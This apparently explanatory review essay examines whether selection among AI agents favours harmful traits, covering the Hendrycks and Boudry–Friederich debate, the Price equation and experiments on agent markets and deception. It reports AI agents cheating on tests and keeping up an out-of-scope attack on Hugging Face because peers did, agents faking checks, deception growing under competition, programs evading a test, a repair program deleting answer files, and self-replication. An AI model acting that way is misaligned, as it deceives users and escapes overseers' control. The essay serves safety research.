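The joint effort also survived the loss of its records. Anderson notes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that OpenAI cleared the original board without detecting it and that the agents eventually set it up again. Anderson offers two overlapping interpretations. Contact with the group may have made each agent behave worse, or the group may itself have been an agent that was less well aligned than its members.

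The agents' behaviour could have simpler explanations than a group goal. They were all taking the same kind of test, and Anderson observes that the group stuck to the narrow aim of getting the answers. Agents with that aim could rebuild a useful message board without a group goal. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suggests that training agents to work under other agents may teach them to copy their peers and comply with their requests. One agent recognised that the attack was outside the intended scope of the task, but continued because others were doing it. The incident had no comparison group, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

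An experiment could separate them by replacing the members. Researchers would first need a group that pursued an outcome absent from every member's instructions. They would then replace the members with new agents, disturb the outcome and see whether the group restored it, as a termite colony repairs its mound after the original builders have died. Researchers have not yet reported such a result for language models.

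Vaid came closest to testing the first step, and found that cheating persisted little once the agents were replaced. Among agents that had seen a cheat accepted and then moved to a new problem with an empty record, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When fresh agents took over with only their predecessors' notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

Even a positive result could be weak evidence of collective agency, because the new agents might have learned the old objective from notes. Each of them would then have that objective, and the group's behaviour would again follow from its members' goals. It would be stronger evidence if the group restored an outcome that none of its current members was trying to achieve.

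## Does natural selection favour harmful traits in AI agents?

Natural selection would spread a harmful trait among AI agents if agents with the trait left more copies and the copies inherited it. Both sides of the debate accept this but disagree about whether people control the copying well enough to prevent it. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition between companies and between countries will weaken that control. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that AI development is more like dog breeding, which has mostly made dogs tamer.

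### What selection requires

In 1970, the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for evolution by natural selection. Individuals must differ from one another (variation), offspring must tend to resemble their parents (heredity), and some kinds of individual must survive and reproduce more than others (differential success). None of these conditions requires genes, so they can apply to languages, products or software.

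Hendrycks argues that AI agents will meet all three conditions. Developers build agents with different goals and abilities, they base new versions on old code, data and designs, and customers adopt some agents more than others. An agent that imitates its predecessor also resembles it, so heredity does not require exact copying.

The Price equation describes how much a trait changes from one round of copying to the next:

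W × ΔZ = Cov(w, z) + E(w × d)

- z is how much of the trait an agent has, and ΔZ is the change in the population's average.
- w is the number of copies an agent leaves, and W is the average of w.
- Cov(w, z) is the covariance of w and z. It is positive if agents with more of the trait leave more copies, and negative if they leave fewer.
- d is the average difference in the trait between an agent's copies and the agent itself.
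- E(w × d) is the average of w × d over all agents. It captures changes that happen during copying.

The equation holds for any population because it only restates how averages work. Using it to show that a harmful trait will spread requires measuring or assuming how many copies each kind of agent leaves. A positive covariance also doesn't show that the trait caused the extra copies. If the cheapest agents were also careless, carelessness could spread because customers chose low prices.

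### A population of corner-cutters

Suppose one agent in five cuts corners, for example by reporting checks it never ran. Users copy each corner-cutter 1.2 times as often as each other agent. Let z be 1 for corner-cutters and 0 for the rest.

The average number of copies, W, is 0.2 × 1.2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.04. The covariance is the average of w × z minus the product of the two averages, which is 0.24 − 1.04 × 0.2 = 0.032. If the copies are exact, d is zero, so ΔZ is 0.032 ÷ 1.04, or about 0.031. The corner-cutters' share rises from 20% to about 23% in one round.

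Each round also multiplies the ratio of corner-cutters to other agents by 1.2. The ratio starts at 1 to 4 and reaches about 9.6 to 1 after 20 rounds, when corner-cutters make up 91% of the population.

But users may detect some corner-cutters and remove them after each round.

| Corner-cutters removed each round | Their share after 20 rounds |
|---|---|
| None | 91% |
| One in ten | 54% |
| One in six | 20% |
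| One in four | 3% |

The share stays at 20% if users remove one in six corner-cutters, because 1.2 × 5/6 is 1, and falls if they remove more. A larger copying advantage requires better detection. If users made two copies of each corner-cutter instead of 1.2, they would have to remove more than half of them each round to reduce the share.

Developers could also change the copies. If retraining made one in ten of the corner-cutters' copies honest, d would be −0.1 for corner-cutters, and their share would level off at 40%.

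The outcome therefore depends on who controls copying, what they can see, and whether they object to the trait. A diner whose assistant books every restaurant in town may know this and still recommend it to friends, because the harm falls on other diners.

### Hendrycks's two premises

Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. He concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, even if some developers succeed in building altruistic ones.

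He uses "selfishness" to mean behaviour that helps an agent spread its own information, often at the expense of others. The agent does not have to intend this. A lion that kills another male's cubs does not plan to spread its genes, but the killing makes the mother ready to mate again sooner.

Hendrycks supports the first premise by arguing that competition forces people to give up control. A company may check its AI's work carefully at first, then stop after months without a mistake. Rivals that keep checking are slower and lose business. He sees a similar trend in the history of AI. IBM's chess program Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, followed rules that people could inspect. Developers later moved to systems that learn for themselves, which perform better but are much harder to understand.

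He argues that when a company must choose the most competitive agent or fail, its choice differs little from natural selection, even though a person makes it. He accepts that coordination between companies and governments could weaken this competitive pressure, but says the coordination required would be unprecedented.

To support the second premise, Hendrycks compares an agent told never to break the law with one told only not to get caught. The less constrained agent has every option the other has, and some extra ones. He also expects that agents will last longer if they are hard to switch off, and that agents that merely seem useful will attract users.

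However, extra options do not always help. An agent may misjudge when it will be caught, and customers may prefer an agent that cannot cheat them. Schelling's bargainers gained by giving up options, and an agent could gain trust in the same way. Whether less scrupulous agents are copied more therefore depends on the market.

### Why kinship and reciprocity might not protect people

Evolution has also produced cooperation. Hendrycks considers several ways this happens and argues that they would help AI agents cooperate with each other rather than with people.

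Kin selection favours helping relatives, who are likely to carry the same genes. Helping can spread when r × b is greater than c, where r is how closely the helper and recipient are related, b is the benefit to the recipient and c is the cost to the helper. If an animal gives up one offspring so that a full sibling can have three more, r is 1/2, so r × b is 1.5, which exceeds the cost of 1. People and AI agents share almost no heritable information, so r is close to zero and even a huge benefit would not be enough. Two copies of the same model have an r close to 1. Hendrycks states the inequality the wrong way round, but his conclusion follows from the correct version.

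Reciprocity favours helping those who may help in return. If an agent gives up 1 unit of benefit to do a favour and gains 3 when it is returned, helping leaves the agent better off on average when the chance of return is above one-third. If people can offer only favours worth 0.5, helping leaves the agent worse off even if they always return the favour. Hendrycks notes that people rarely cooperate with ravens for this reason. A good reputation doesn't solve the problem if people also have little to offer agents that earn one.

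Group selection favours groups whose members cooperate. But a mixed group of people and AI agents would beat a group of AI agents alone only if the people contributed something. Hendrycks adds that group selection can make groups more hostile to outsiders. Chimpanzees, for example, cooperate within their troop and attack other troops.

These arguments are strongest for a future in which AI systems no longer need people. Today's agents depend on people for chips, electricity and permission to run, so an agent can still gain by serving people. People can also choose to copy the more helpful agents, which does not require kinship or a returned favour.

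### Dogs, aircraft and selection by people

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but those conditions are minimal. They use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea of "Darwinian spaces", in which a process can be more or less Darwinian in several respects. In typical biological evolution, parents pass small, undirected changes to their offspring. AI developers, by contrast, can redesign a system from scratch, borrow ideas from competitors and predict some of the effects of a change. Most importantly, they can choose which systems to keep.

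Borrowing, one of these differences, blurs the lines of descent, but it can also spread harmful traits between agents that have no common ancestor. In Vaid's experiments, cheating spread because agents could see one another's work, even though nobody copied the agents themselves.

Boudry and Friederich define a domesticated population as one whose reproduction people control. Breeders have made many dogs docile by killing aggressive animals or preventing them from breeding. These dogs satisfy Lewontin's conditions just as wolves do, but selection has pushed them towards obedience.

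Hendrycks's first premise is plausible if "natural selection" includes selection by people, but his examples of selfishness, such as lions and cuckoos, come from selection without people. He still has to show that competition makes developers favour the same traits that selection in the wild favours.

Boudry and Friederich doubt that natural selection will favour harmful traits in AI agents, because competition has made some dangerous technologies safer. They cite aviation, where airlines want a reputation for safety and regulators investigate accidents. After the Lockerbie bombing in 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am, legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. They also cite nuclear power, whose safety standards have risen over several decades.

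The airline example works best for harms that customers suffer themselves. Passengers have a reason to avoid unsafe aircraft, but the user of an overbooking assistant benefits from its behaviour. Markets would then favour the harmful trait unless regulators or the people harmed could penalise it. Boudry and Friederich also admit that AI may be harder to regulate than aircraft, because it has many more uses and its developers understand its workings less well.

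They accept that domesticated AI could still be dangerous. Some breeders want aggressive dogs, and an army could select the deadliest weapons. But the danger would then come from what people chose to breed, rather than from a failure to control breeding.

### When harmful agents are hard to detect

An agent that understood how people select AI systems might hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich reply that this argument is partly circular, because the agent must already be selfish to want to hide it. For the process to be Darwinian, selfishness would also have to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it.

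This reply is weaker against concealment that arises by chance, without agents knowing about the inspections or intending to evade them. Suppose 19% of agents cut corners in ways that are easy to catch, and users remove one in four of them each round. Another 1% cut corners in ways that are harder to notice, and users remove only one in 20 of these. Both kinds still leave 1.2 copies each before removal. The corner-cutters' total share falls from 20% to about 11% after 12 rounds, which looks like success. But the less visible kind keeps growing, and by round 30 corner-cutters make up 39% of the population.

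*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) reaches a similar result in a general model. If an AI's number of successors depends on both its real ability and its success in misleading evaluators, evolution increases both. The model assumes that the two contributions add together and evolve independently. Tests that do not rely on human judgment could remove the pressure to deceive people, though agents might still game the tests. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), an experiment with competing agents, deception emerged as the agents revised their own behaviour.

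Boudry and Friederich concede that AI systems would be much more dangerous if they were to "go feral", meaning reproduce without human control. If such systems also varied and competed for money and computing power over many generations, selection could favour dominance and resistance to being switched off. Even then, selection might not be blind, because intelligent systems could plan their successors, but this would not protect people if those plans ignored human interests.

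### Breeders and ecosystems

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry resumed the debate in April 2026 with *Evolvable AI*, published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). They warned that AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve may soon emerge. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment without such control. This distinction is similar to the one Boudry and Friederich draw between domesticated and feral systems.

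The evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels worry that AI research is moving towards an ecosystem. Unlike Hendrycks, they do not argue that ordinary competition between AI companies already amounts to dangerous natural selection.

Tierra is a small simulated ecosystem of self-copying programs that compete for memory and processing time. Parasites have evolved among them, which is evidence that selection can produce parasitism in software. But researchers keep Tierra in an isolated environment, so it is not evidence that this has happened in the wild.

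The Darwin Gödel Machine is a harder case. It picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a modified version and tests the result. Müller and colleagues see this as a step towards an ecosystem. In a letter to PNAS, Boudry argued that they had overstated how close AI was to dangerous evolution. He expands on this in an essay, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, pointing out that people chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents leave successors.

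Each side describes a different kind of control. *Real-World Robot Evolution*, an earlier article about evolving machines, classifies systems by whether people take part in selection and, separately, whether they take part in reproduction. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, software produces the new agents, but people set the standard for success. This makes it more like an ecosystem than ordinary software development is, but people can still change the tests or stop the program.

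Müller and colleagues raise three objections to the comparison with domestic animals.

Farmers breed cows for milk and sheep for wool, which do not help the animals escape, but developers select AI for intelligence, which could help it escape. Boudry replies that chess programs have become far stronger than any human player without becoming harder to control. But chess programs only choose moves in a game. An agent that can write code and use the internet has many more ways to get round restrictions. OpenAI's agents got round theirs when they attacked Hugging Face, and doing so did not require a history of natural selection or a desire for power.

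Another objection is that many different people select AI systems. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public. A company may favour docility, while people who use its model favour agents that hold attention, avoid filters or attack computers. Boudry answers that dogs and crops also had many independent breeders, and that varied preferences make it less likely that all AI systems will become selfish in the same way. This is a reasonable reply to the claim that selfishness will take over everywhere, but varied preferences offer less protection against a harmful minority of systems, which may be enough for a serious attack.

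The last objection is that imperfect control selects for the AI systems that escape it, just as antibiotics kill susceptible bacteria and leave resistant ones to multiply. In *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's announcement of the PNAS article, the researchers recommend central human control of AI reproduction that is "absolute and complete". They add that an evolving system could be dangerous without human-level intelligence, since even the rabies virus manipulates its hosts.

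Boudry agrees that feral AI would be hard to eradicate, and he expects some AI systems to go feral eventually. But he thinks an arms race is more likely than a catastrophe. Defenders have contained computer viruses for decades, and parasites rarely wipe out their hosts.

Boudry and Friederich list most computer viruses as only marginally Darwinian because the viruses have no source of variation. This weakens their comparison between viruses and AI, since the long record of containing viruses is little evidence about software that adapts to the defences against it. Boudry also acknowledges that early humans drove several large animals to extinction, but he regards this as an exception because humans were so much more intelligent. He expects feral AI to face equally capable defending AI, so his reassurance depends on those defenders being available and reliable.

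### What the precautionary principle settles

*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) answered the letter in July. It appeals mainly to the precautionary principle, as governments stated it in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment. Under this principle, where serious or irreversible damage is possible, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent it.

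They also argue that the danger may be near, citing experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, and others in which AI systems exploited security flaws to make unauthorised copies. They say this ability did not evolve but could make uncontrolled evolution possible.

These experiments weaken the claim that AI systems cannot reproduce without human help. They do not show natural selection, because the copies were identical. For selection to occur, copies would have to differ in ways their successors inherited, keep finding computers to run on, and survive long enough for successful variants to spread.

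On selective breeding, the reply points out that testers can observe a complex AI system's behaviour but cannot fully understand its inner workings, so they may miss rare, catastrophic failures. Boudry accepts that this is probably true but notes that breeders worked for thousands of years without any knowledge of genetics. Their record is reassuring about common, visible traits, such as aggression in dogs, but less so about a failure that appears only in unusual circumstances, especially if people have already copied the system millions of times.

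The precautionary principle answers the objection that governments should wait for proof that dangerous evolution has begun before they regulate. Under the principle, they need not wait if a measure is cheap and the damage could be irreversible. But the principle is not evidence that such evolution is likely, or that current AI development resembles an ecosystem more than a breeding programme.

The argument also doesn't remove the need to estimate probabilities. Suppose a measure would halve the risk of a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion. If the measure costs $1 billion, it is worthwhile on average if the original risk is above 0.2%. If it costs $100 billion, including the benefits people give up, the risk has to be above 20%. A larger possible loss lowers both thresholds, so the argument is strongest when the loss could be the collapse of society.

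Müller and colleagues argue that the only acceptable course is to prepare for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. This goes further than the Rio Declaration and, unlike it, does not explicitly limit action to cost-effective measures. They also find it alarming that Hendrycks and their own team independently had the "intuition" that regulation is urgent. But their articles cite Hendrycks and use much of the same evolutionary theory, so the agreement is weaker evidence than two independent conclusions would be.

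In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry objects that precaution can harm people by depriving them of useful technology. He argues that opposition to nuclear power led to more deaths from air pollution, and that suspending the AstraZeneca vaccine over blood clots ignored the larger number of clots caused by COVID-19. Still, he accepts that catastrophic and irreversible risks may call for special caution, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents.

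The two sides therefore agree on the measure most directly aimed at feral AI. It is harder to decide whether governments should also restrict models with public weights or automated AI research. People still have some control over these, and restricting them would have greater downsides. Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators need measurable criteria before they can decide such cases.

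### Could people and AI evolve as one?

The debate so far has treated people and AI as separate populations, but the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey has asked whether they could become parts of a single evolutionary individual, a unit that varies, reproduces and undergoes selection as a whole. He developed the idea in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023) and returned to it with Michael Hochberg in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025).

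Such a merger produced the complex cells of animals and plants, which arose when one microbe came to live inside another. Biologists call this a major evolutionary transition. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* explains that a common feature of these transitions is that things that once reproduced separately can afterwards reproduce only as parts of a larger unit.

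Rainey suggests that a merger might begin through "ecological scaffolding", in which the surroundings make a group reproduce as a unit before it can do so by itself. For example, cells might live in scattered ponds. If one pond's cells die out, cells from a thriving pond recolonise it. The thriving pond has in effect left a descendant, so selection can act on whole ponds even though the cells cannot reproduce as a group by themselves.

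For people and AI, the scaffolding could be a social custom in which parents give each child a copy of their own personal AI. If everyone had such an AI, and it learned from them and affected how many children they had, then pairs of people and AIs would vary, pass on their traits together and differ in reproductive success. The pairs would therefore meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection.

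This could protect people in a way Hendrycks's argument omits. An AI that could reproduce only through its owner's family would gain nothing by harming that family's chances of having children. People might still lose much of their independence, as the microbes inside complex cells did. Selection would favour human-AI pairs that left more descendants, whether or not the people were happy or free.

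The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* describes the idea as still speculative. Shi (2026) adds in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* that a human–AI pair could become an evolutionary individual without having a single mind.

Current AI products also lack the inheritance that Rainey's scenario requires. Companies update and replace their models for all users at once, so children are unlikely to inherit the AI their parents used. A company can release several new models in a year, while human generations last decades, so selection between companies' models would act much faster than selection between families. A model could also spread without helping any family to survive.

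## What have experiments on selection among AI agents shown?

Selection among AI agents can spread a harmful trait that nobody rewards. In the clearest demonstration, from October 2026, a simulated market that charged agents for long answers filled up with agents whose answers were nearly always wrong. Other experiments that look like evidence of AI evolution either did not separate selection from other causes of change or involved no selection among agents. In every experiment with language models, researchers set the rule for success, so the results are weak evidence of how often selection would do harm outside the laboratory.

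### A market for arithmetic

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) created populations of 20 agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives with each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent in a population had to solve the same problem, such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936).

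Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In the accuracy market, agents paid a 500-unit penalty for each wrong answer. In the token market, they instead paid 1 unit for every token they wrote. Agents whose balance fell below zero were removed. To replace each one, the researchers' software picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had Claude rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation".

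The agents had no memory and received no feedback. Neither they nor the model that rewrote the prompts was told the payment rule or that agents could go bankrupt. The agents therefore could not plan for the market, and a population could adapt to it only through selection among prompts.

Selection was strong in both markets. In the accuracy market, an agent had to get 80% of its answers right to break even. The first agents got 37% right, so they lost an average of 215 units a round. In the token market, an agent broke even at 100 tokens, but the first agents used about 309, which would bankrupt a typical agent in the fifth round.

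Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a neutral condition without payments or bankruptcies. In each round, software removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of other agents, also chosen at random. Each condition had ten runs.

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Token market | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
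| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

The surviving prompts reflect these changes. Late prompts in the accuracy market included "Double-check your calculations", while one in the token market read "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten token-market runs, every agent in the final population descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral condition.

### Why the neutral condition matters

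A population can change even if every agent has the same chance of being copied, because copying may make some changes more likely than others. In the neutral condition, agents are removed and copied at random, so the covariance in the Price equation is zero on average and any consistent change comes from rewriting during copying.

Accuracy in the neutral condition rose by 29 percentage points, perhaps because Claude's rewrites tended to encourage more elaborate answers. The rise was not statistically significant after correction for 12 tests (p = 0.117). But ten runs could easily be too few to detect a real effect, and the uncorrected p-value was 0.039, below the usual threshold of 0.05. Pilgrim and colleagues accept that the rewriting may have been biased.

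If the drift was real, it could account for up to about half of the 57-point rise in the accuracy market. The share is probably smaller, because rewriting had fewer chances to raise accuracy in that market, where only about 19 agents were replaced per run, compared with about 48 in the neutral condition.

In the final rounds, which give a fairer comparison, accuracy was significantly higher in the accuracy market than in the neutral condition, and significantly lower in the token market. Selection in the token market overcame a drift that was probably in the opposite direction. The researchers could attribute every change to selection except the longer answers in the accuracy market, because answers had also grown longer in the neutral condition.

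Other research also suggests that language models do not vary things at random. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had models alter small programs 300 times in a row and accepted every valid change, so there was no selection. In 87% of these chains, more than 93% of the changes led back to a program structure the chain had already visited. A conventional method that makes random changes did not converge in this way. Without such a neutral condition, a researcher could mistake this convergence for adaptation.

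### Traits that change together

Accuracy collapsed in the token market, where wrong answers were not penalised. This happened because agents that used more tokens also tended to be more accurate, so selection on either trait shifted both. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. The model is much better at hard sums when it writes out the steps, so prompts that discouraged writing also produced mistakes. The correlation was nearly as strong in the neutral condition, so selection had not created it.

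Pilgrim and colleagues compare the surviving agents to Hendrycks's selfish ones. The survivors stayed in business by giving useless answers cheaply, although none was pursuing its own interest. This supports Hendrycks's claim that harmful behaviour can spread without being intended.

However, the harm was limited to wrong sums, and the researchers deliberately chose two traits they knew were linked. They used one model and one kind of task, and adjusted some settings after a pilot. The experiment does not show that more dangerous traits, such as deception or resistance to being switched off, are linked to anything customers would pay for.

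The collapse also depended on customers paying as much for wrong answers as for right ones. By the final round, agents in the accuracy market used 283 more tokens per answer than those in the token market, but were wrong 84 percentage points less often. If the token market had also fined wrong answers, the accurate style would have been more profitable at any fine above about 337 units (283 ÷ 0.84). If customers checked only one answer in ten, the fine would have to be ten times as large. Pilgrim and colleagues suggest testing a market that prices both accuracy and token use, but have not yet done so.

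### Cooperation across generations

Selection can also favour helpful traits. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), 12 agents played a game in which a donor gives up some of its resources and the recipient gets twice that amount. All the agents prosper if everyone gives, but each can gain by keeping its own resources while others give. After 12 rounds, the richer half survived, and six new agents created their own strategies by modifying the survivors'. Each run lasted ten generations, and there were five runs for each of three models.

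Cooperation grew over the generations in three of the five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Those three started with average donations of 50% to 54%, while the two that failed started at 44% and 47%, so a small difference at the start may have decided the outcome. GPT-4o populations became slightly poorer in all five runs. Several Gemini 1.5 Flash populations improved for a while and then collapsed.

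It is unclear how much of this was due to selection. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Claude might therefore have become more cooperative over the generations regardless of which agents survived. Vallinder and Hughes raised this possibility, and Pilgrim and colleagues added their neutral condition to address the same problem. Vallinder and Hughes also told the agents that the best performers would survive, so the agents could plan for selection.

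Selection probably played some part. In six generations of the most successful Claude run, the agents that survived were more generous than those that dropped out. This happened in only two generations of the best GPT-4o run.

### Users who copy successful users

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 users who each picked one of three language models and told it to act either selfishly or for the good of the group. The models had written their strategies in advance as computer code. After each set of games, every user compared its payoff with that of another user chosen at random, and was more likely to copy the other user's choices if that user's payoff was higher.

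Willis and colleagues ran 2,000 generations of this process, 100 times for each of three games and two group sizes. Users also occasionally changed their choices at random. These changes favoured neither attitude, so without selection about half of the users would have chosen the collective attitude on average.

| Group size | Users with the collective attitude | Share of possible benefit achieved |
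|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18% to 56%, depending on the game | 57% to 91% |
| 64 | 9% to 19% | 4% to 23% |

One of the games shows why group size matters. Each player can keep 1 unit or contribute it to a fund, which doubles the money and divides it equally among all players. Contributors get back half of what they put in when the group has four players, but only about 3% when it has 64. Small groups are also sometimes made up entirely of cooperative agents, which do so well that other users copy them.

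Users had only a mild preference for higher payoffs. They copied an equally successful peer 50% of the time, and a peer with the largest possible payoff advantage 73% of the time. This weak selection was enough to make selfish agents dominant over many generations.

But these users cared only about their own payoffs. Willis and colleagues left out brand loyalty, the inconvenience of switching and any dislike of selfish behaviour. They regard their results as indications of risk, not predictions.

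### Learning and training

Agents can also become more harmful without selection among them. In *Evolving Deception*, agents running on six models competed for contracts in 50 invented business scenarios. Each agent knew its true abilities, but the client saw only what the agents claimed. After a bidding session, an agent reflected on the result and rewrote its instructions. When the instructions did not mention deception, the GPT-5 agent's win rate rose from 6% to 48% after the rewrite, and the Qwen agent's rose from 8% to 44%.

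Deception was already common before the agents revised anything. Across the six models, 84% to 94% of sessions contained at least one falsehood before revision, and 90% to 98% did after. The share of turns containing a falsehood rose more clearly, from 64% to 78% for GPT-5. So the experiment is better evidence that competition can increase deception than that competition can create it.

The paper calls deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy". In biology, this means that once nearly everyone uses a strategy, no rare alternative can spread. Testing that claim would require a population in which successful agents leave more copies. In the experiment, each agent revised its instructions only once, and nobody removed the losers or copied the winners, so the agents learned individually from competition rather than undergoing selection.

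In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Twenty simulated readers chose between two versions of each message, and El and Zou trained the model on the version that most of them preferred. Harmful content increased in most comparisons, although the models were instructed to stay truthful.

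The paper's summary reports a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media, which reflects a rise from 1.7% to 4.8% in the share of Qwen's posts that contained disinformation. With the same training, Llama's share fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. Misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches rose from 0.9% to 1.3%, but the training hardly made those pitches more persuasive, so the deception brought little competitive gain.

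El and Zou also checked whether real people responded as the simulated readers had. Participants preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions to the original model's in 56% of 925 comparisons. Training therefore made the descriptions slightly more persuasive to people, but the check did not establish whether misleading claims caused the gain.

Selection in this experiment acted on messages, not on agents. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It compares the training of a single model to an organism's development, and uses the term "evolution" only for changes across whole models and their successors.

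The experiments therefore meet Lewontin's three conditions to different degrees.

| Experiment | Variation | Heredity | Differential success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilgrim and colleagues, markets | Different prompts | New agents receive rewritten copies of prompts | Unprofitable agents go bankrupt |
| Pilgrim and colleagues, neutral condition | Different prompts | New agents receive rewritten copies of prompts | Only by chance |
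| Vallinder and Hughes | Different strategies | New agents adapt the survivors' strategies | The richer half survives |
| Willis and colleagues | Different models and attitudes | Users copy both | Users favour choices that pay well |
| *Evolving Deception* | Different models and instructions | Agents revise themselves but leave no copies | None |
| El and Zou | Different messages | The trained model imitates winning messages | Readers choose between messages, not agents |

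### Parasites and hidden improvements

Older experiments with self-copying programs restricted selection much less. In Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray developed in 1990, copying errors supply the variation. The system removes programs that are old or cause many errors, but nobody sets a goal for the rest.

Ray (1995) reports that parasites, immunity to parasites and cheating all evolved from a single program that could only copy itself. The parasites lacked copying code and ran a neighbour's instead, which made them shorter and quicker to copy. "Hyper-parasites" then evolved and took over the parasites' processor time. According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of such cases, Ray had expected to spend years adjusting the system, but complex ecologies appeared the first time it ran without crashing.

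Ray designed Tierra's programming language so that programs could survive random changes, which would break most software. Language models may remove that obstacle for AI agents, because they can vary instructions without making them unusable. In the arithmetic markets, every agent submitted an answer in every round, even after many rewrites of the instructions.

Avida, a later system that biologists use to study evolution, is weaker evidence that parasites will arise unprompted. *Time-travelling pathogens and their risk to ecological communities* explains that Avida treats parasites and free-living programs as separate types, and neither can evolve into the other. But one Avida experiment gives a clear example of concealment. A researcher named Ofria wanted to stop the programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a program mutated, the system measured the mutant's copying rate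 in a separate test and deleted any mutant that was faster than its parent.

Copying rates stayed level for a while, then began to rise. Some programs had evolved to stop copying when they received the test's inputs, which were always the same, and to copy quickly everywhere else. Ofria then varied the inputs to match the normal environment. Programs evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying, which gave them a chance of passing the test. Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent.

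This case is relevant to Boudry and Friederich's argument that an AI system must already be selfish to want to hide its selfishness. Avida's programs are short lists of instructions that cannot want anything, yet they evolved to hide their speed because the test deleted faster programs that did not hide it. However, Ofria was able to notice and fix the problem because he could still measure the programs' copying speed outside the test.

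Unplanned solutions also appear when people do set a goal. In one experiment with GenProg, which evolves repairs for faulty software, a program scored well if its output matched files containing the correct answers. One program deleted those files, and the scoring software then gave that program and all its competitors perfect scores.

### Selection by people

Developers already use selection to improve AI agents. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey of such methods, describes software that scores a collection of prompts, keeps the best and has a language model combine or vary them. This process closely resembles the arithmetic markets, but developers control the selection. They choose how prompts are scored, and they can read the winning prompts and reject any they dislike.

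People also wrote the rule for success in the token market, but the population still acquired a trait that no customer would want. The comparison with domestic animals is therefore reassuring only if people check for the harmful trait, and a company that chooses agents by price may not notice that they have become less accurate. A company that did notice could change the rule or restore an earlier prompt. Nobody in the experiment had that role, so the results show what happens when people leave a selection rule unchanged for 25 rounds.

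Selection among deployed systems also differs in its units and pace. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* describes the relevant population as whole models that companies copy, modify, release, keep or abandon. A new model can take months to develop, and its developer tests it for many traits before release. Users can copy a successful prompt within minutes, but may also keep a worse one out of habit.

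*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that AI systems have copied themselves in test settings, but in the experiments on selection among language-model agents, the researchers' software did all the copying. None of these experiments measured which deployed agents people copy, how closely the copies resemble the originals or whether harmful traits make copying more likely, all of which are needed to apply the Price equation.

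One of the pressures in the experiments also exists outside them. Most commercial AI providers charge for tokens or limit their use, which gives customers a reason to prefer agents that write less. Pilgrim and colleagues expect careless agents to fail where customers verify the work, but in many fields customers cannot or do not. For example, checking a summary of 500 documents can take as long as writing it, so an agent that skipped half the documents might keep its customers.

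## Can proofs, analogies and simulations be evidence about something that has never happened?

Proofs, analogies and simulations can be evidence about an event that has never happened, but only when combined with a further claim about the world. A proof applies to real systems only if its assumptions hold for them. An analogy is informative only if the cause at work in the familiar case also operates in the new one, and a simulation only if it resembles the real system in the respects that matter. For all three AI risks, these further claims are less certain than the mathematics. Doubt about the claims lowers a high estimate of risk but can raise a very low one.

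### From a proof to the world

A proof can be correct and still describe nothing real. *Credible Worlds* (Sugden, 2000) discusses a famous example, George Akerlof's 1970 model of the used-car market. In the model, every car is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner, but only the owner knows how good it is. Suppose the cars' values to their owners are spread evenly from zero upwards, and the price is $6,000. Owners offer only cars worth $6,000 or less to them, so the average car on sale is worth $3,000 to its owner and $4,500 to a buyer. No buyer will pay $6,000 for it. The same happens at every other price, so no one buys a car.

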